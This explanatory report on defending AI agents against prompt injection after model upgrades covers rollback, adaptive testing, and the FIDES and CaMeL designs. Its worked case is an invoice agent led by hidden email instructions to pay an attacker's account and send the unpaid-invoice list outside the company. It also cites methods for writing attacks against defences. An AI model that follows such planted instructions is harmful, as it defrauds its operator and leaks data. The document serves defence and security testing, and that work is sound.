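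Tests need repeated runs because a model's answers to the same question can vary. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open-weight models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the questions whose results had really changed. A company can save money by running every test once or twice and then repeating only those where the versions disagree. It should confirm those results with fresh runs, or it will mistake some chance differences for real changes.

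The scoring method can also make a model seem to have declined. On the instruction-following benchmark, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking ignored small differences in format. In a security test, the company can avoid much of this problem by checking what the agent did. If the dummy server recorded a message to the attacker's address, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent wrote in its reply.

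### What rolling back can and can't undo

A company can roll back quickly only if it has kept the old system prompt, filters and tool settings along with the model's name. Restoring the old model with a prompt rewritten for the new one would create a combination that nobody has tested.

Users may also have come to depend on the new version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how well search results match a query. It found that reversing a successful upgrade could worsen more cases than the upgrade had. The company has to weigh the security problem against the features it would lose, and may prefer to roll back only the agents that can send mail or make payments.

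A more selective approach would send the old model only the cases that the new one is likely to handle worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found some support for this, but no single signal identified the cases that had got worse across all kinds of task. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions worked better for code and harder mathematics. None of these tests involved attacks, and a hijacked model might well be confident, so the approach isn't yet a dependable security measure.

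Rolling back to the old version doesn't recall emails the assistant has already sent or remove instructions planted in its memory. A company also can't roll back once the provider retires that version. If it gets three months' notice and spends ten weeks testing, it has only about three weeks left to roll back. It makes sense to start testing when the replacement comes out instead of waiting for the retirement notice.

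### Stale tests and small budgets

Any fixed set of attacks becomes less informative over time. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIArena* that many defences first looked effective and later proved much weaker. Because providers can train new models on published attacks, a company that tests with the same ones will overestimate the improvement. The company can keep some of its own attacks unpublished, but the provider will receive them during testing, and the contract determines whether the provider may train on them.

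Rerunning stored attacks is still an easy way to check for old weaknesses, but it can't show that a new version is safe. A model that resists every stored attack but fails against many new ones probably has defences fitted to known examples.

Cost is the main obstacle to adaptive tests. If one run of an agent costs ten cents, comparing two versions with 2,940 trials each would cost about $590, which even a small company could afford. An adaptive test that made 250 attempts at each of 2,940 scenarios would cost $73,500 for the new version alone. Staff would also have to write the scenarios and check the results.

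Small companies have some cheaper options. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes using coding assistants such as Claude Code to read a defence's code, find its hidden prompts and assumptions, and write attacks against it. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% against three recent defences. A developer could do the same with their own product in a test environment. The adaptive attacks by He and colleagues used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the injections, yet succeeded on up to 92.5% of the 40 tasks against one undefended model. For a company with a small budget, 40 varied scenarios and a persistent attacker are probably better than 3,000 rewordings of old attacks.

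### Who should pay for the tests

If 1,000 companies move to the same new model, much of their testing will repeat the same work. A shared test could measure the model's resistance once, using thousands of varied attacks, with a published result for each technique. Each company would then only have to test what is specific to its own product, such as its tools, permissions and prompts.

There is a good case for providers to pay for testing new model versions. They decide when a model changes, can test it before any customer depends on it, and can spread the cost across all their customers. They already run many such tests for their system cards. Extending these tests to every model they sell, including the cheaper ones, would cost them far less than it would cost their customers to test separately.

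An outside body could choose the attacks, keep some of them secret and publish the results, so that a provider couldn't pick tests its model would pass. The provider would pay a fixed fee whatever the outcome. Cisco already runs a public leaderboard that covers more models than its May study, though Cisco has its own products to sell. Chang told Help Net Security that buyers should ask how a model holds up against multi-turn, adaptive attacks. A large bank could insist on an answer before signing a contract, but a small firm has little leverage unless the results are public.

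If every company relies on the same shared test, an attack that the test misses could work against all of them. Companies that can afford to write some attacks of their own therefore still have reason to do so. They could add the successful ones to the shared collection once the provider has had time to respond.

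## Limiting the damage when a model's defences fail

Even a careful upgrade test can miss an attack, and the provider can change a filter the day after the test ends. So a company also has to decide how much harm an attacker could do by taking control of its agent. In its August 2026 list, OWASP advises designers to expect that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

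### An invoice agent after a bad upgrade

Suppose a manufacturer's agent reads supplier emails, looks up the matching invoices and prepares payments. The old model ignored instructions hidden in emails, but the new version follows them. An attacker poses as a supplier that is owed €48,000. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to pay the invoice into a new bank account and to send the list of unpaid invoices to an outside address.

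If nothing limits the agent, it pays the attacker and sends the list. The agent uses only tools the company gave it, so no alarm goes off. The company probably finds out when the real supplier asks for payment.

| Measure | Fake payment | Stolen invoice list | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions: the agent can pay only accounts in the supplier register, which it can't edit | The payment system rejects the new account | The agent still sends it | A wrong amount goes to a real supplier |
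| Separation: the component that chooses actions never reads the email | It never receives the instruction to pay | It never receives the instruction to send | The email supplies false details that the agent uses |
| Limits on destinations: mail goes only to registered suppliers, and the agent can't open web addresses | No effect | The mail server blocks it | Data goes to a permitted address that the attacker can read |
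| Human approval before money leaves | The clerk may notice the new account | No effect, unless sending also needs approval | A hurried clerk approves it |
| Logging | No effect | No effect | Losses continue until someone reads the log |
| A switch that turns off tools | Stops later payments | Stops later messages | The first losses have already happened |

Logging and the switch work best with a spending limit, because together they cap the loss:

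largest loss = daily payment limit × days until someone turns the tools off.

A company with a limit of €20,000 a day could lose €100,000 if it reads its logs every five working days, but only €20,000 if it reads them daily. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* relays a security vendor's account of a large financial firm whose customer-service agent leaked account data for weeks. The vendor doesn't name the firm, so nobody can check the story, but a leak could plausibly go unnoticed for weeks if no one reads the logs. Automated monitoring can shorten that delay, although *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such tools slow the agent down and make mistakes.

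### Why a rule in code survives a model change

The company could put the rule "pay only accounts in the supplier register" in the system prompt or in the payment software. In the prompt, the model processes the rule along with the attacker's text, and a new model may respond to the two differently than the old one did. Suppose the old model broke the rule in one out of 1,000 attacks and the new one breaks it in one out of ten. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails would then have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, up from 2%.

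A few lines of code in the payment software compare the account number with the register. They give the same result whichever model made the request. The check also helps when a model makes an ordinary mistake or takes an action nobody asked for.

Code can also have flaws, as LiteLLM did, but engineers can find and repair the faulty line, and the provider's next model won't undo the repair.

Permissions have a different limit, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains by comparing access control to a gate that can only allow or block. The invoice agent needs to read the list of unpaid invoices and write to suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to send the list outside the company. The paper therefore recommends tracking where data flows as well as keeping permissions narrow.

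### FIDES puts labels on data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft research design that gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it. If Ana and Ben may read an invoice record, and Ben and the supplier may read an email, then only Ben may read a summary of both.

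Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. It allows a payment only if the agent had read no untrusted text before choosing to make it. It can also restrict a message to people allowed to read everything in it.

With these checks alone, the agent could no longer pay anyone after reading one supplier email. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable and showing the planner (the model that chooses actions) only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model, which has no tools, extract the invoice number. To check whether the email contains an invoice, it can restrict that model's answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker almost no room for instructions. The planner can still read the email itself, but the checks then block its payments or refer them to a person.

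Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of planted attacks. With GPT-4o, a basic agent carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks switched off and none with them on. The basic agent also carried out none once it had the same checks, so the checks provided the security. The hidden variables mainly preserved usefulness, as shown by the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

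| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The banking result is the most relevant to the manufacturer, and the loss there is large. Many of the failed tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent. A stronger model can recover some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

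The zero also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a company has no list of the fields attackers will use. If the manufacturer forgets that suppliers can write in the "reference" field of an invoice, the agent will treat whatever an attacker puts there as trusted.

The tested policies also didn't require a tool's inputs to be trusted, so a false account number could pass from the email to the payment tool inside a variable without the planner seeing it. The manufacturer would need a policy that accepts account numbers only from the supplier register. FIDES doesn't stop planted text from corrupting a summary either, and an observer may learn something from which tools the agent calls.

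Labels can also spread until they block harmless work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents in which each agent kept the most sensitive label it had encountered. When all messages between five agents went through one coordinator, the share of tool calls with a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher than with ideal direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents helped, but no arrangement solved the problem. The simulation did not use language models, so the size of the effect in a real company is unknown. The manufacturer would still need a way to lower a label when that is safe, and an attacker could try to exploit that mechanism.

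### CaMeL makes the plan before reading the email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, is stricter about planning. The invoice agent would work as follows.

1. The planning model sees only the clerk's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the day's emails, extracts the invoice numbers, looks them up and prepares the payments.
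2. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps the text of the emails from the planning model.
3. A quarantined model without tools extracts the invoice number and amount from each email.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

The hidden command to send out the invoice list does nothing, because the program has no step that sends it and the email can't add one. The email can only affect which of the program's existing steps run.

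The fake bank account is harder to stop. If the program takes the account number from the email, the plan runs as written and pays the attacker. The attacker doesn't need a hidden instruction, since a false invoice would be enough. CaMeL can prevent this with a policy on the payment tool. *SPA* (2026) points out that such policies can express rules that simple labels can't, but that CaMeL's security then depends on people writing each tool's policy correctly and completely.

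In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinator gives work to specialists. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
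| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Hijacking rates vary little between models once each agent runs CaMeL, which is useful to a company worried about its next upgrade. Without CaMeL, GPT-4.1 was far easier to hijack than GPT-5.5, but with it the difference almost disappeared. The GPT-5.5 row doesn't show that the model is safe by itself, because the tests used a fixed set of attacks and Peters-Gill and colleagues expect stronger ones to work.

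The few attacks that still succeeded all had the same cause. In the manufacturer's case, a mail agent might summarise the attacker's email, and the coordinator might then paste the summary into its instructions to a payment agent. The payment agent treats those instructions as trusted, so its planning model reads the attacker's text. A company that divides one agent into three can therefore lose protection even though each one is secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, with the interpreter enforcing the split.

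Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study, so an independent test is useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences using injections that a model rewrote after seeing which ones worked. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, and this finding is somewhat more credible because several of the researchers had developed a competing defence.

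CaMeL also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did on four of the five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues separately tested it on industrial tasks and found that putting CaMeL in each agent cut task success by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, task success fell by 13.4 points. Extending the protection across agents reduced task success by another 3.2 points on average.

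CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) estimates, based on older GPT-4 response times, that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. That delay would annoy a customer in a chat window but hardly matters for payments that a company prepares overnight.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the design can't handle a task whose steps are in the untrusted text, such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks". Such requests are also the most dangerous. Ma and colleagues' fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests. A clerk who asks the agent to "prepare payment for invoice 4471" is safer than one who asks it to "deal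 with today's emails", whatever defence the company uses.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES gives a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. An agent that prepares payments with a few fixed tools has little need to do that.

Copying only part of CaMeL's design may achieve nothing. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a simplified version, a gate on the commands that an agent can run on a computer, left attack success roughly unchanged. This result applies only to the simplified version, not to CaMeL itself. The same study found that Progent, a tool that restricts an agent's privileges, cut task success by 64–75% on three of four models, whereas Ma and colleagues measured a loss of at most seven percentage points in their own tests. The manufacturer can't rely on either figure and would have to measure the loss on its own invoices.

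### How many approvals a person can give

A company can require a person to approve an agent's actions, but people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. Data labels can reduce the number of requests. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals that agents needed on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed. FIDES, which uses data labels, asked only when an action failed its checks and needed about 19.

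If the manufacturer makes 200 payments a day and each approval takes a minute, a clerk spends three hours and 20 minutes approving them. A reduction of the same size would cut this to about an hour and 20 minutes. The actual saving could be much smaller, because the work of the manufacturer's agent depends more on the content of emails than many of the benchmark's tasks do.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness, because they compared them with agents that act without asking anyone. Many products already ask for approval. When no one was available to give it, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version that takes the rules into account when planning, 59.1%. The comparison is fair for companies that would otherwise require approval for every consequential action. A company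 that lets its agent act freely would still find the agent less useful with these defences, though it is also taking the greatest risk without them.

Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a whole email instead of approving each action that follows from it. For a harmless email with ten tasks, that means one decision instead of ten. But a clerk could vouch for an email without seeing text hidden in it, such as white letters on a white background. For payments, it is safer to show her the account number, the amount and the matching entry in the supplier register, all taken from the company's own records and not from the agent's summary.

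Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. The agent could look up an invoice after a basic check, move a file with a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and make a payment only with strong approval. Both work for a security company, and they haven't tested the scheme on CaMeL, but it focuses the clerk's attention on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

Human approval can catch ordinary model errors that both research designs would miss. FIDES and CaMeL are built to stop planted instructions, and they treat the user and the tools as trusted. A clerk might spot that the model has misread €4,800 as €48,000, but neither design would detect it.

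### The off switch and the fallback model

A switch is only useful if it works when the model doesn't follow instructions. Cancelling the agent's password for the payment system is therefore more reliable than telling it to stop making payments, which depends on the model that has just failed. If the agent had separate passwords for reading mail, sending mail and preparing payments, the manufacturer could cancel the last two and still let staff search invoices.

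After that, the company needs another way to pay its suppliers. It could return to the old model if the provider still offers it, or switch to a fallback model from another provider if that model wouldn't fail for the same reason. Staff could also prepare the payments by hand for a few days. A small company may find that cheaper than maintaining a second model all year, as long as someone still knows how to do the work.

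A fallback model needs its own injection tests, because it may be easier to attack than the model it replaces. It also needs testing with the company's controls switched on, because a model that works well in an ordinary demonstration may fail too many tasks once those controls apply. Under the same rules, FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

Moving the agent also takes preparation:

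- **The prompt.** Instructions written for one model may work poorly with another. Costa and colleagues wrote theirs using GPT-4o on office tasks and then reused them with other models, which is convenient but may have held the other models back.
- **The tools.** Each supplier has its own format for tool requests. For CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to describe exactly what every tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any results. A company has to do this only once for each tool, and can reuse the descriptions with the next model.
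- **The permissions.** If these are in the payment software, they stay where they are. The fallback model gets the same supplier register and the same daily limit.

### What to put in the contract

A contract can give the company time to prepare for a change and information after something goes wrong, though it can't stop a fraudulent payment. Providers' published policies are most specific about model retirement.

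| Subject | What providers' published policies offer | What the manufacturer would want |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | Anthropic keeps the weights fixed under each model name, but may change the safety classifiers and other software around them | Notice before a change to filters or tool handling, with time to rerun tests |
| Retirement | OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, with exceptions for safety or compliance; Microsoft's Azure normally retires them 18 months after launch | A fixed date, and enough overlap to test the replacement and roll back |
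| Security incidents | Retirement and versioning policies don't cover these | Prompt notice of any flaw that could have exposed its data or misused its tools, with the dates and products affected |
| Audit | Retirement and versioning policies don't cover this either | Recent results from outside testers, and permission to attack its own agent |

Companies can't always rely on published notice periods when planning. OpenAI gave only half its stated minimum notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the manufacturer might plan for three months even if the policy states six.

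Incident notices matter because customers may have no way to tell that a provider has fixed a flaw on its own servers. OpenAI fixed the ShadowLeak flaw without telling even Radware, the security company that had reported it. Unless a manufacturer is told about such a flaw, it has no reason to search its logs for the affected weeks.

A right to inspect the provider's data centre would do little for a manufacturer with no specialists to send. Test results would help it more, especially figures on how often prompt injections sent by email succeed. A large bank may be able to negotiate for these, but a small firm will probably have to accept the standard contract. It can get more protection by limiting the agent's permissions, which it can do without anyone's consent.

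### How this compares with OWASP and NIST

OWASP's advice largely matches these measures. In its 2026 list, excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs) rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool and narrower permissions. OWASP also recommends limiting how many requests one source can make, mainly to control costs and prevent disruption. The manufacturer's daily limit on payments is a similar control.

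Prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks appear in public databases.

The list describes what companies should do, but not how to make software enforce it. OWASP may be starting to address this gap. In September, OWASP (2026) took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to turn its guidance into controls that work while an agent is running.

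NIST, like OWASP, doesn't expect existing defences to stop every attack. OWASP links its listed risks to NIST's frameworks, so a company that already follows NIST doesn't need a separate programme. Tallam and Miller base their risk levels partly on NIST's general guidance on "zero trust". Under this principle, a system checks each request instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. The guidance dates from 2020, before companies had agents of this kind, but the principle suits a payment system that receives requests from a model.

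The Center for Internet Security gives similar advice to American state governments. Help Net Security reports that the Center recommends recording which systems and data each AI tool can reach, keeping permissions narrow, requiring human approval for sensitive actions and reviewing logs regularly.

### How many companies do this, and what it costs

There is much better evidence on how many organisations use AI than on how many restrict what it can do. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers in US states and territories, 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. That figure doesn't show how many had restricted the tools' permissions. OWASP's new list was downloaded more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, but the download count doesn't show how many organisations followed its advice.

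The closest figure is from PYMNTS, whose research arm found in 2025 that 98% of business leaders were unwilling to let AI agents take actions in their core systems. If companies do as their leaders say, nearly all of them already use the strictest permission limit. But the question was about willingness, and an agent can do damage through an employee's mailbox without touching a core system. Cobalt's clients had also left most of the serious flaws found in their AI applications unresolved, which suggests that many companies with such applications still have security work to do.

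Some of these measures are much easier to adopt than others. A check against the supplier register, a daily payment limit and a list of permitted email addresses require little code and block few legitimate payments. A person does have to confirm each supplier's new bank details, ideally by calling a number the company already had. Many finance departments already do this because false invoices were a common fraud long before companies used AI agents to read them.

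FIDES and CaMeL take more work than the simple checks, because someone has to label the data, write a policy for every tool and deal with the tasks that the agent can no longer finish. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of connected systems could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. For a manufacturer that pays known suppliers, the simple checks probably prevent most of the possible loss from fake payments. FIDES and CaMeL make more sense for an agent that has to read strangers' text, use confidential data and write to new people, because no fixed list of accounts or addresses can cover that work.
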